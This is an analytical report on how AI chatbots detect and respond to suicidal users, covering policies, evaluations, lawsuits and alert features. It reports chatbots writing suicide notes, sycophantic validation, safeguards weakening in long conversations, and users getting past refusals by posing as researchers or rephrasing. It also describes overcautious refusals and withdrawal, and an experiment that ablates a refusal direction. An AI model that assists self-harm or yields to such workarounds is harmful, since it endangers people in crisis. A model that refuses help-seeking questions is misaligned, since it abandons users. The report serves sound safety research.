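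That improvement is hard to get because, with the same classifier, the company would have to require a higher score before flagging someone, and would miss more people as a result. If the stricter setting caught only 70% of those at risk, 450 people would go unnoticed instead of 150. False flags also add up when a classifier reads every message. Someone who sends 50 messages a week, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, has almost a 5% chance of at least one that week if the mistakes are independent.

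These odds are acceptable for a banner. At the 1% rate, about seven people see it by mistake for each person who is rightly shown it. Most of them lose a few seconds, and some may have milder troubles and be glad of it. If a product alerted another person with the same accuracy, it would send about seven unjustified messages for each justified one. Each message would reveal that the user might have discussed self-harm, and could frighten a parent or start an argument that the user can't easily undo.

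Human review can remove many of the mistakes, but it is expensive. If each flag took ten minutes to check, 11,335 flags a week per million users would occupy about 47 full-time reviewers. At the 0.1% rate, about ten would be enough. OpenAI can manage with a small team partly because it sends alerts only for people who have signed up, and presumably also because it passes only the most serious flags to reviewers.

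### Scanning as surveillance

One objection to scanning conversations for distress is that it is surveillance and people who know about it will hide what they feel. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines or conceal suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. They also describe a writer who, while suicidal, got around a chatbot's safeguards by claiming to be a student doing research. If 30% of the 1,500 people at risk disguised their messages completely, the classifier that catches 90% would find only 945 of them, or 63%. Those who hid would probably include many of the people most afraid to ask for help elsewhere.

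But this evidence is indirect, because people who fear being sent to hospital may not fear a classifier. The model has to process a message to answer it anyway, so showing a helpline number in response intrudes very little. The objection is much stronger when staff may read the chat or someone else may hear about it. OpenAI's alerts partly address it, because the user chooses the contact in advance and the notification contains no transcript. The safety summaries are harder to defend because they preserve what a user may most regret having written, and OpenAI says only that it keeps them for a limited time.

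Users can also learn from a chatbot's replies to hide their distress. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of risk. Someone who finds that the chatbot doesn't invite them to say more when they mention despair may stop mentioning it, even if they don't know about classifiers.

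## What assistants say to a suicidal user

Suppose a user types, "I can't do this any more. Help me write a goodbye letter to my mum." The assistant should decline to write the letter and respond to the despair in the message. If it deals only with the request, it will either write the letter or refuse and leave the user alone with the despair.

### Refusing a request and refusing a person

A refusal is a reply in which the assistant doesn't engage with what the user wrote. An assistant that won't write the letter but asks about the user's despair hasn't refused in this sense, because it is still talking to the user about what is wrong. The table shows four kinds of reply to the same message.

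| Kind of reply | What the assistant might write | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | Withholds the letter and ignores the despair |
| Referral alone | "I can't help with that. Please call or text 988." | Adds a phone number, but still ignores what the user disclosed |
| Supportive engagement with referral | "I won't write that letter, but it sounds as though things have become unbearable. Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight? You can call or text 988 now, and you can keep writing to me too." | Withholds the letter, asks about the danger and offers human help |
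| Harmful compliance | A finished letter, perhaps with a kind remark and a helpline number | Helps the user prepare to die |

An assistant's kind tone can hide that it has complied with a harmful request, because adding a helpline number to a goodbye letter doesn't make the letter any less harmful. An assistant can also give several kinds of reply in one conversation. For example, ChatGPT refused twice to write a suicide note for Sophie Rottenberg before it wrote one.

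Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor who has studied chatbots' replies, told the Associated Press that they mostly responded to suicidal thoughts by putting the problem "right back on the person" with advice to call a hotline. Companies can reasonably defend this because a helpline number is short and accurate, and every further sentence is another chance for the model to write something harmful.

The case for saying more comes from research on people. Judd and colleagues cite evidence that asking someone directly about suicide in clinical settings doesn't plant the idea, though many people fear it will, and may even reduce suicidal thoughts. They also cite a meta-analysis of nearly 50 years of trials, in which treatments that addressed suicidality directly worked better than those that avoided it. But humans asked the questions and gave the treatments, so this research applies to chatbots only by analogy.

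An assistant can engage with a suicidal user without agreeing with them. Saltz and Leibowicz write that if someone says they are a burden, a skilled clinician would acknowledge the pain and then suggest looking at the evidence for that belief together. A chatbot that has learned to please may only acknowledge the pain. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists validation without sycophancy among the main challenges companies face.

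### What the companies' documents promise

In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz compared what six AI companies had published about suicide and self-harm. Most pointed users to crisis resources, but they disagreed about what else a chatbot should write. DeepSeek's terms of use didn't mention the subject.

The table starts from that survey and adds later features of ChatGPT and Claude. The row for Character.AI, a companion app, comes from the company's safety announcements in 2024 and 2025.

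| Product | How its maker wants it to reply | What the product adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Acknowledge the user's feelings, offer grounding exercises, and guide them to professional care | A panel with crisis lines; notes on danger signs from earlier chats; optional alerts to a chosen contact |
| Claude | Stay supportive, and encourage contact with trained helpers and trusted people | A banner with local helplines; a free safety plan |
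| Gemini | When a prompt very probably concerns self-harm, show crisis resources and stop the conversation | Filters for dangerous content; parental controls |
| Meta AI | With teenagers, avoid discussing suicide or self-harm and point to expert resources | Protections for teenagers; for outside developers, a classifier they can choose to use |
| Grok | Never promote or assist harm to human life, including the user's own | Crisis resources, which reportedly appear inconsistently |
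| Character.AI | Avoid promoting suicide or self-harm | A pop-up with a helpline when users type certain phrases; no open-ended chats for under-18s |

Grounding exercises draw someone's attention back to their surroundings, for example by having them name things they can see and hear. A safety plan is a written list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact.

These documents don't fully predict what a user will read. Of the six policies, Google's comes closest to only referring users elsewhere for help, yet when Saltz and Leibowicz sent Gemini a request about self-injury, it replied at length with sympathy, ways of coping and helplines. ChatGPT refused a similar request, asked whether the user was safe, explained that urges usually pass within about 20 minutes and suggested slow breathing. It then invited the user to write about what was making the day so hard. Another chatbot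 answered a question about suicide with only a one-sentence refusal and a link to a prevention organisation.

In a short published protocol, Anthropic tells users that Claude will "remain supportive" when they express distress, as well as refer them to help. Anthropic bases this commitment on crisis intervention research about reducing isolation and helping people feel heard. A helpline banner appears both for users in distress and for those worried about somebody else. The protocol gives no figures for how often Claude replies well or how often the banner appears when it should.

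Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude in March of that year and found that it responded well when testers clearly signalled a crisis. It showed crisis resources, let users contact 988 from within the app, and held firm when they pushed back or changed the subject. It was much less reliable at judging when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere. Common Sense Media advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support. Anthropic already restricts Claude.ai to adults.

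### The scores companies give themselves

In December 2025, Anthropic said it tests Claude's replies without a system prompt, so the results reflect the trained model without the instructions and banner that Claude.ai adds. In the simplest test, Claude receives one artificial message about suicide or self-harm with no earlier conversation. When the message showed clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 replied appropriately 98.6%, 98.7% and 99.3% of the time, respectively, according to Toolnavs.

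The scores were lower in longer conversations, at 86% for Opus 4.5 and 78% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also had the models continue real conversations between users and older versions of Claude, which the users had shared as feedback. Opus 4.5 replied appropriately 70% of the time in this test and Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. The test is hard because a model tends to match the earlier replies in a conversation, including the bad ones.

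OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired reply in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, as scored by an automated grader. Clinicians who compared replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. But the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so the 91% score is less precise than it looks.

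Claude's 98.6% and GPT-5's 91% are not comparable. Anthropic's figure comes from single messages with obvious risk, while OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, and each company wrote its own definition of a good reply. Both companies have since released newer models.

An assistant with an excellent score on single messages can still fail during a long conversation. If each reply independently had a 98.6% chance of being appropriate, a user in crisis who sent 50 messages would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one bad reply (1 − 0.986⁵⁰). In practice, mistakes cluster in certain conversations, so fewer users would be affected than this suggests, but those users would get several bad replies each.

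### Outside tests in 2025 and since

McBain, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known early test from outside the companies. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, from very low (such as a question about national statistics) to very high (where an answer could directly help someone die). The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times each, for 9,000 replies in total, and recorded whether each reply answered the question directly.

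None of the chatbots directly answered any question at the highest risk level, while ChatGPT and Claude directly answered every question at the lowest. Between those extremes, the chatbots were about as likely to directly answer a high-risk question as a low-risk one. The Associated Press described them as inconsistent on less extreme questions that could still harm people.

Gemini was by far the least likely to answer directly. Its odds of doing so were 0.09 times ChatGPT's, while Claude's were twice ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT answered a question directly 60% of the time, Gemini would do so about 12% of the time and Claude about 75%.

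ChatGPT often avoided direct answers to questions about getting help, including low-risk ones about online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. Avoiding such questions is not always safer than answering them, because it can withhold help from someone who is trying to stay alive.

The study was narrower than its 9,000 replies suggest, because they came from asking the same 30 questions 100 times. This repetition shows how consistent a chatbot is, but not how it responds to other questions. McBain and colleagues also tested only single exchanges, and they recorded whether a reply was direct but not whether it was kind or accurate.

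Also in 2025, Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues tested 29 chatbots, including many mental health apps, in *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*. They sent each one a series of messages, based on the Columbia scale, that indicated increasing suicide risk. No chatbot met their demanding standard for an adequate reply. Fifteen met a looser standard, and the other 14 were inadequate. Many misunderstood the context or failed to provide emergency contact details, which almost any standard would require.

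Both studies are now out of date as descriptions of products, since recent models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide in Transluce's tests. The weakness that McBain and colleagues found between the extremes has been more persistent. A few of the models Transluce tested still helped with farewell notes, and most of the models Peart and colleagues tested did too little about distress that emerged gradually.

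### A model that stopped inviting people to talk

It is harder to notice an assistant gradually withdrawing from a user than complying with a harmful request. Judd and colleagues looked for withdrawal in OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that is about as capable as GPT-4o mini. They chose seven risk factors for suicide, including hopelessness, a past attempt and past self-injury, and arranged them in different orders to make five fictional clients. Forty-three therapists and trainees played the clients, disclosing one risk factor per message in their own words, and rated 829 of the model's replies.

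The model almost always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. It named a specific service, such as a helpline, in only 41% of replies and invited the client to keep talking about the problem in 14%.

Invitations to keep talking also became rarer as the client disclosed more. When the seventh message disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance after the first message. But the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk explicitly, so it apparently detected the danger better as the conversation went on.

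Judd and colleagues call this withdrawal potentially stigmatising. But the clients were scripted, only one therapist rated each reply, and the exact rates may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude. The scripts also moved on to a new problem with every message, whereas a real person might have stayed on one subject if the model had asked about it.

### Fewer refusals, riskier replies

*Risk and Refusal* (October 2026) is good evidence that developers need to do more than make models willing to engage instead of refusing or withdrawing. Goel and colleagues gave eight models 1,504 posts from a Reddit community for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from a collection of social media posts about self-harm, and 243 from X. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.8 Flash and six open models, most of them small.

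Each model replied to each post under four conditions. It received the post alone, the post with a label describing its content (such as self-harm or feeling like a burden), the post with a protocol that clinicians on the team had helped to write, or the post with both the label and the protocol. The protocol distinguished three levels of concern and explained for each how to acknowledge the disclosure, check whether the person was safe and bring in support.

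GPT-5-nano graded every reply without information about which model or condition had produced it. It recorded whether each reply was a refusal, and vague reassurance that ignored the post counted as one. It also checked for 29 faults, such as inattention, stigma, false information and uncritical agreement. A reply with at least one fault counted as risky.

When given only the post, Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of the time, depending on the collection, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 9% to 19% of the time. Most of the other models hardly ever refused. Risky replies were much more common, ranging from 18% to 64% across the models on the Reddit posts.

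The label led the models that refused most often to engage more. Llama's refusal rate on Reddit posts, for example, fell from 12.9% to 1.2%. But no model gave significantly fewer risky replies to those posts, and four gave significantly more.

| Model | Risky replies to Reddit posts, no label | Risky replies, with label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 56.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% |
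| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7% | 64.4% |

On the posts from X, labels also reduced Gemma's inattentive replies from 11.9% to 6.2%, but replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. These included irrelevant or untrustworthy resources and unnecessary advice to escalate. I suspect the label made the situation look serious but didn't help the model decide how to respond.

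The protocol alone significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and collection, and it also reduced refusals in the models that refused most. The protocol and label together significantly reduced risky replies in all 24, and only 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to Reddit posts were still risky. A company that uses a classifier to warn its chatbot that a user may be suicidal should therefore include instructions with the warning.

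I expect a smaller benefit in practice. The same team developed the protocol and adapted the list of faults, so a reply that follows the protocol will tend to do well on the list. Each test also looked at only a single reply to a public post, and people may write differently to a chatbot in private.

### Switching refusal off inside the model

Goel and colleagues also investigated why models refuse suicidal posts at all. Each layer of a language model represents text as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers for ordinary harmful requests and for harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm. They averaged each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space, and the further along it a message lies, the more the model tends to refuse.

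This direction also predicted refusals of suicidal posts, although none were used to construct it. In random pairs of one refused and one answered post, the refused post lay further along the direction about nine times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. Llama may therefore turn away someone in despair through much the same mechanism as someone asking for help with a crime, though this doesn't prove that it "mistakes" one for the other.

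The researchers then removed the direction to see what would happen. If *h* is the list of numbers and *d* is the direction, scaled to length one, the edited list is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

If a toy model has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the refusal direction lies along the first, the edit removes the part that points towards refusal and leaves the rest unchanged, giving (0, 4).

After this edit, Llama's refusals fell from 34.0% to 0.3% on a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many that it had refused. Removing a random direction made little difference. But risky replies rose from 48.2% to 71.9%, and the share of replies that mentioned suicide or self-harm fell from 73.7% to 52.6%. Risky replies from Phi-4-mini rose by a similar amount. Even without this problem, the edit would not be a usable remedy, because it also cut Llama's refusals of ordinary harmful requests from 87% to 2%.

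A final experiment tested whether the clinicians' protocol improved replies or only made the model more willing to reply. The protocol moved Phi-4-mini's internal numbers away from refusal, so the researchers kept the protocol but pushed the numbers back towards refusal. Refusals of Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, yet only 3.7% of replies were risky, compared with 44.7% without the protocol. So in Phi-4-mini the protocol mostly improved what the model wrote, beyond making it more willing to reply. The result for Llama was less clear, because random changes to its internal numbers reduced refusals about as much as deliberate ones.

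### Guessing at the cause of someone's pain

An engaged and sympathetic reply can still misjudge the person. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined how models reply when someone mentions who they are. They took 1,307 posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or milder distress and added one sentence to the start of each, such as "I'm gay", "I'm Muslim", "I'm straight" or "I'm a teacher". Including the original, this made 16 versions of each post, which they gave to six models under two sets of instructions. Only the added sentence differed between versions, so it explains any consistent difference in the replies.

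On the suicidal posts, the sentence about the user's identity made little difference on average to whether models refused, recognised risk or offered crisis resources. But when it named a marginalised identity, several models more often attributed the person's distress to hardship connected with that identity. For example, a man who mentions that he is gay and says his job is crushing him might get a tender reply about the pain of rejection, which he never brought up.

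The researchers call this "compassionate othering", a term from earlier work on how sympathetic people can see someone only as a member of a group. A reply about rejection also gives the man no practical help with the job, and he may conclude that even the chatbot isn't listening.

Models have some reason to connect a user's identity with their distress, because people usually mention things that are relevant. When a post opens with "I'm gay", readers naturally connect it with what follows, perhaps more than they would a passing mention. Discrimination also contributes to many people's distress, and a chatbot that never raised it would fail them. Goel and colleagues recommend asking the user before drawing a connection, which works whether or not there is one.

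### Raine v. OpenAI and very long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), say the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and eventually helped him with specific information. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, which would mean that the company failed to respond adequately to a risk it had detected.

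OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

Both accounts could be largely true. A chatbot can refer someone to help 100 times and still do serious harm in another reply. The number of referrals also doesn't show whether ChatGPT ever addressed why he wasn't following them. It is much harder to establish whether he would have died without ChatGPT, and the chat log isn't enough to determine this.

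Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that, on the day the teenager's parents sued, OpenAI published a post on the safeguards it hoped to improve. The company admitted that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, because parts of the model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly offers a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates those safeguards.

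Safeguards can weaken in long conversations, plausibly because the model bases each reply on everything before it, so hundreds of intimate messages can outweigh what it learned from shorter examples. Users can also get past a refusal, deliberately or not, by rephrasing a request until the chatbot complies. In October 2025 OpenAI said that its updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. Anthropic's lower scores in longer conversations suggest that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

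The Raine case is now one of the coordinated lawsuits over GPT-4o listed in a court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Judicial Council of California coordinated the lawsuits in San Francisco because they raise common questions, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. By 1 December 2026, 33 cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

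A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win by proving that a defect in its design caused the harm, even if OpenAI took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, in which case the families would have to prove that the company was careless.

The newest plaintiff is the father of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to The San Francisco Focal, he alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and helped his son schedule social media posts to appear after his death. If that is right, the newer model helped with a practical task whose purpose was clear, a failure that Transluce's tests would have led us to expect.

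The father also complains that ChatGPT didn't end the conversation when his son disclosed suicidal thoughts. Bloomberg Law notes that the Raines similarly object in their complaint that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. These objections put the families at odds with the clinicians who worry about models withdrawing from people in distress.

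I think the clinicians are right about most conversations and the families have a point about some. When a chatbot can reliably withhold harmful help, ending the chat mainly abandons the user. Once its safeguards start to fail, every further message adds danger, and a company that can't repair them mid-conversation would do better to end the chat and put the user in touch with a person. OpenAI's admission means it can't assume a chat that began safely will stay safe. But if juries punish companies only for conversations that continued, companies will have a strong reason to end far more conversations than they should.

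### What happened to the user afterwards

Almost none of these tests followed a real person after the reply. McBain's team asked invented questions, therapists in Judd's study played invented clients, and in Goel's study the people the models replied to never saw the replies. Clinicians' ratings show whether a reply fits professional guidance, most of which concerns conversations between humans.

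A reply that meets those standards could still turn out badly. A warm, attentive chatbot might keep someone writing until four in the morning when a curt one would have driven them to wake their sister, though the curt one might also have convinced them that nobody cares. Checking replies against a list of 29 faults can't show which outcome followed, because it happens after the conversation ends. The chat logs in the lawsuits do come from people whose fate is known, but lawyers collected them because those people died, so the logs leave out similar conversations that people survived.

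Deaths are too rare for most trials to measure, and even a trial that counted suicide attempts would have to be large. Suppose that 2% of users who disclose suicidal thoughts attempt suicide within some period, and that a better kind of reply would cut this to 1.5%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 11,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No university could easily recruit that many people in crisis, but OpenAI estimates that it has more than a million such users a week, so it could find them within days.

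Consent and privacy are bigger obstacles than sample size, because researchers would have to contact people again about suicidal thoughts they had disclosed in private. A company could start with a smaller trial of adults who had agreed in advance to take part. It could randomly assign each person one of two replies that clinicians consider safe, such as one that opens with a helpline and one that opens with a question. The next day, it could ask participants whether their suicidal thoughts had eased and whether they had told someone else about them.

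## Passing a user on to human help

A chatbot can't physically stay with someone through a crisis or drive them to a hospital, so a good response to a suicidal user usually involves bringing in another person. The table lists the ways to do this, ordered by how much control each takes away from the user.

| Option | What happens | What the user still controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpline number | The chatbot or a banner shows a number to call or text | Whether to make contact |
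| Prompt to tell someone | The chatbot suggests talking to a friend, relative or clinician, and may help find the words | Whom to tell, when, and whether to do it at all |
| Warm handoff | The helper connects the user directly to the next source of help | Whether to accept |
| Alert to a person chosen in advance | The company tells the user's contact that something may be wrong | Who the contact is, and whether to have one |
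| Alert to a parent | The company tells a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's | Little, once the accounts are linked |
| Emergency call | The company asks the police or an ambulance to find the user | Almost nothing |

The options near the bottom give the user less choice but require less effort, which matters when someone is too exhausted or ashamed to make a phone call.

### Whether people use a helpline, and whether it helps

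Some evidence suggests that helplines help callers. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2007) studied 1,085 suicidal callers to eight US crisis centres. Callers' intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell during the call. Among the 380 callers reached again in the following weeks, hopelessness and pain had fallen further. But the study had no comparison group, and people tend to ring at their worst moment, so some would have felt better anyway. Adam Hoffberg and colleagues (2020) reviewed 33 studies of crisis lines and found little high-quality evidence that they work.

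Getting people to ring at all is harder. The best evidence comes from Koko, a peer-support app whose software looked for posts that signalled a crisis and offered crisis services to the people who wrote them. Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock (2019) found that only 21.8% of these people said they were "very likely" to use the services. Common reasons for not doing so were that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. The researchers randomly assigned some users to a short automated exchange about whatever was putting them off, and those users reported using crisis services 23% more. Only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up questions, so the true effect could be quite different.

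OpenAI already has a help page that addresses one such obstacle by explaining that people don't need to be in immediate danger to contact a crisis line. The Koko result suggests that ChatGPT should ask users what is stopping them from ringing, then give them that sort of information in the conversation.

Research on search engines provides more evidence on whether people see a helpline number than on whether they call it. Sebastian Scherr, Mario Haim and Florian Arendt (2019) ran automated searches in 11 countries and found that Google's suicide-prevention box appeared much more reliably in some places than others, largely because of language.

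The scores that OpenAI and Anthropic publish measure how well the chatbot replies, not how many users then ring a helpline. Platformer points out that hotline messages are easy to ignore, and none of the 53 people in Ajmani and colleagues' survey rang one. California's annual reports will count referrals from July 2027, but they will include referrals that users ignore. Companies would learn more by counting how many people tap the number and, with a helpline's cooperation, how many of those taps lead to a conversation.

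### Warm handoffs

In a warm handoff, a doctor walks a patient down the corridor to meet a therapist. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study by Anand and Desai (2023) in which adolescents with depression or anxiety engaged more with care after warm handoffs than after electronic referrals. However, the mental health service was in the same clinic, and the study was correlational, so doctors may have given warm handoffs to the families who were keenest to go.

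Some evidence also supports staying in touch after the first contact. Barbara Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied suicidal patients at US veterans' emergency departments. Some hospitals helped patients write a safety plan and then phoned them until they had started treatment or no longer wanted the calls. Over six months, 3.0% of these patients showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% at hospitals giving usual care. The researchers did not randomise the hospitals, and the calls came from trained staff.

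A chatbot could offer something similar by opening a chat with a crisis counsellor, passing on a summary if the user agreed, and staying in the conversation until the counsellor answered. A user who had spent an hour explaining everything to ChatGPT would not have to start again. A button that dials 988 saves some effort, but the user still has to explain the situation to the counsellor.

As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that provided direct human support for self-harm instead of referring people elsewhere. Participants at the workshop for which they wrote their primer called the warm handoff a largely unsolved design problem. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals people could reach through ChatGPT, but that building it would take time. Staffing is an obstacle. If a tenth of the roughly 1.2 million people a week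 in OpenAI's estimate accepted a handoff, counsellors around the world would have about 120,000 more conversations every week.

### How Trusted Contact works

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, brings in someone the user already knows. In settings, the user can name one person, who must be at least 18 (19 in South Korea) but doesn't need a ChatGPT account. The contact receives an invitation that explains the role, and the feature becomes active only if they accept within a week. If they decline, the user can ask another adult. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

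Months later, she tells ChatGPT that she wants to die, and OpenAI's software flags the conversation. ChatGPT warns her that it may notify her brother, encourages her to contact him herself and suggests ways to start. OpenAI's reviewers aim to decide within an hour whether to notify him. If they find the conversation concerning, he gets an email, a text or an in-app notification.

ChatGPT's notice to a trusted contact says that the user "may be going through a difficult time" and asks the contact to check in, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend*. The contact can open further details, which say that the user discussed suicide, but never sees the conversation. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask the user plainly about suicide, avoid guilt or judgement, and ring the emergency services if the user may be in immediate danger. It also tells contacts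 that they are not responsible for the user's safety.

The warning tells the woman about the alert and gives her a chance to speak to her brother before anyone else does. But even a one-hour review can be too slow. Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 people after a suicide attempt, and nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between first thinking of suicide in that episode and making the attempt. Trusted Contact is better suited to a crisis that builds over an evening or a week. It also depends on one person seeing a message, and her brother may be asleep when it arrives.

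The closest evidence on involving people chosen in advance comes from a trial by Cheryl King and colleagues with 448 adolescents in hospital because of suicide risk. Half of them nominated adults they trusted, and staff trained these adults and phoned them weekly for three months. The programme had little effect on suicidal thoughts over the first year and none on suicide attempts. But when the researchers checked death records 11 to 14 years later, 2 young people in the programme had died of any cause, compared with 13 in the other group. The difference is large, but it rests on 15 deaths, and the trial was not designed to measure it. OpenAI gives a contact a link to guidance, which is much less support than the adults in the trial received.

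### Who has switched it on

*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (NPR, September 2026) described how hard it was to find out about Trusted Contact. The reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never been told about it. A producer who opened a new account saw no mention of it while signing up. When she asked the voice version about the feature, it suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when someone is typing about suicidal thoughts.

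A suggestion at that point comes rather late, because nothing happens until the contact accepts. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. In focus groups, people in peer support groups run by Ursula Whiteside's organisation had also asked for a contact they could set up while thinking clearly.

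OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Enrolment matters a great deal because the later steps can only help users who have named a contact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of users at serious risk have a contact, the software flags 70% of those, reviewers confirm 80% of the flags, and 80% of contacts see the message in time. Then someone would check on about 45 of every 1,000 users at risk (0.10 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.80). Perfect software and reviewers would raise that to 80, while enrolling half of these users instead would raise it to 224.

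Some people will not enrol, no matter how prominent the feature is. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR she doubted that a bot could help suicidal people past the belief that they are a burden. Sophie Rottenberg's parents would have come at once, but she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from them, so she might well not have enrolled.

### Alerts to parents

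ChatGPT's alerts for teenagers came first, in September 2025. After a parent and a teenager link their accounts, OpenAI may notify the parent if its software and human reviewers find signs of acute distress. The parent can't read the chats, and the notice contains only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was adding notifications about eating disorders.

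These alerts did badly in a test that October. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes how testers at the institute, which is run by Common Sense Media, wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. No parent received an alert for any of these accounts. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the testers suspected that the system depends on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is. ChatGPT also failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made.

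Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Not all 450 prompts necessarily called for an alert, so the two alerts don't give a success rate. But a teenager who plainly tells ChatGPT that she wants to die shouldn't need weeks of history before anyone responds, although waiting for a pattern would be a sensible way to avoid false alarms. A parent who has linked the accounts may take the lack of an alert to mean that all is well.

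The system also has to identify which users are teenagers. When testers registered as adults, their accounts never switched to the teenage version, even after the testers wrote that they were 13.

Character.AI involves parents less directly. Since March 2025, it has offered them a weekly email showing how long their teenager spends on the app and with which characters, but not what the teenager writes. In California, Adam's Law will soon require alerts to parents about self-harm.

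A parent is usually the right person to tell, since parents can take a child to a doctor and stay with them overnight. But a boy may be suicidal because his father hits him, or because he is gay and his parents would throw him out. An alert to that father could make things worse, even if it reveals only that the boy is in distress. Reviewers can check the conversation for signs of this, but a teenager who has just linked accounts with his father may not mention it. Letting teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would give reviewers an alternative. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring a trusted contact for teenagers, with parental oversight.

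### Why OpenAI did not call the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. The policy still seemed to apply to adults in April 2026. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company notifies the police of imminent and credible risks to others. In the most serious cases where users are a danger to themselves, ChatGPT directs them to seek emergency help.

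OpenAI's policy for teenagers has changed. Sam Altman wrote in September 2025 that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. In a document from the following month, OpenAI (2025) also mentioned sharing what "parents or emergency responders" need to protect a teenager.

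The case for calling emergency services is clearest when a man who lives alone writes that he will kill himself tonight and then stops replying. He has no contact to alert, and a helpline can't ring him without his number. Facebook has taken this view. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year after its software or other users flagged concerns. Facebook did not publish what happened to them afterwards, so the number doesn't show how many were in danger or were helped by the visit.

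A visit can also do harm. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, people with experience of suicidal crises said that "active rescue", in which a helper sends emergency services, can be fraught, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the US recorded signs of mental illness in about a fifth of the people killed. Very few visits end in a fatal shooting, but armed officers may come to a frightened person's door because of something they typed in private.

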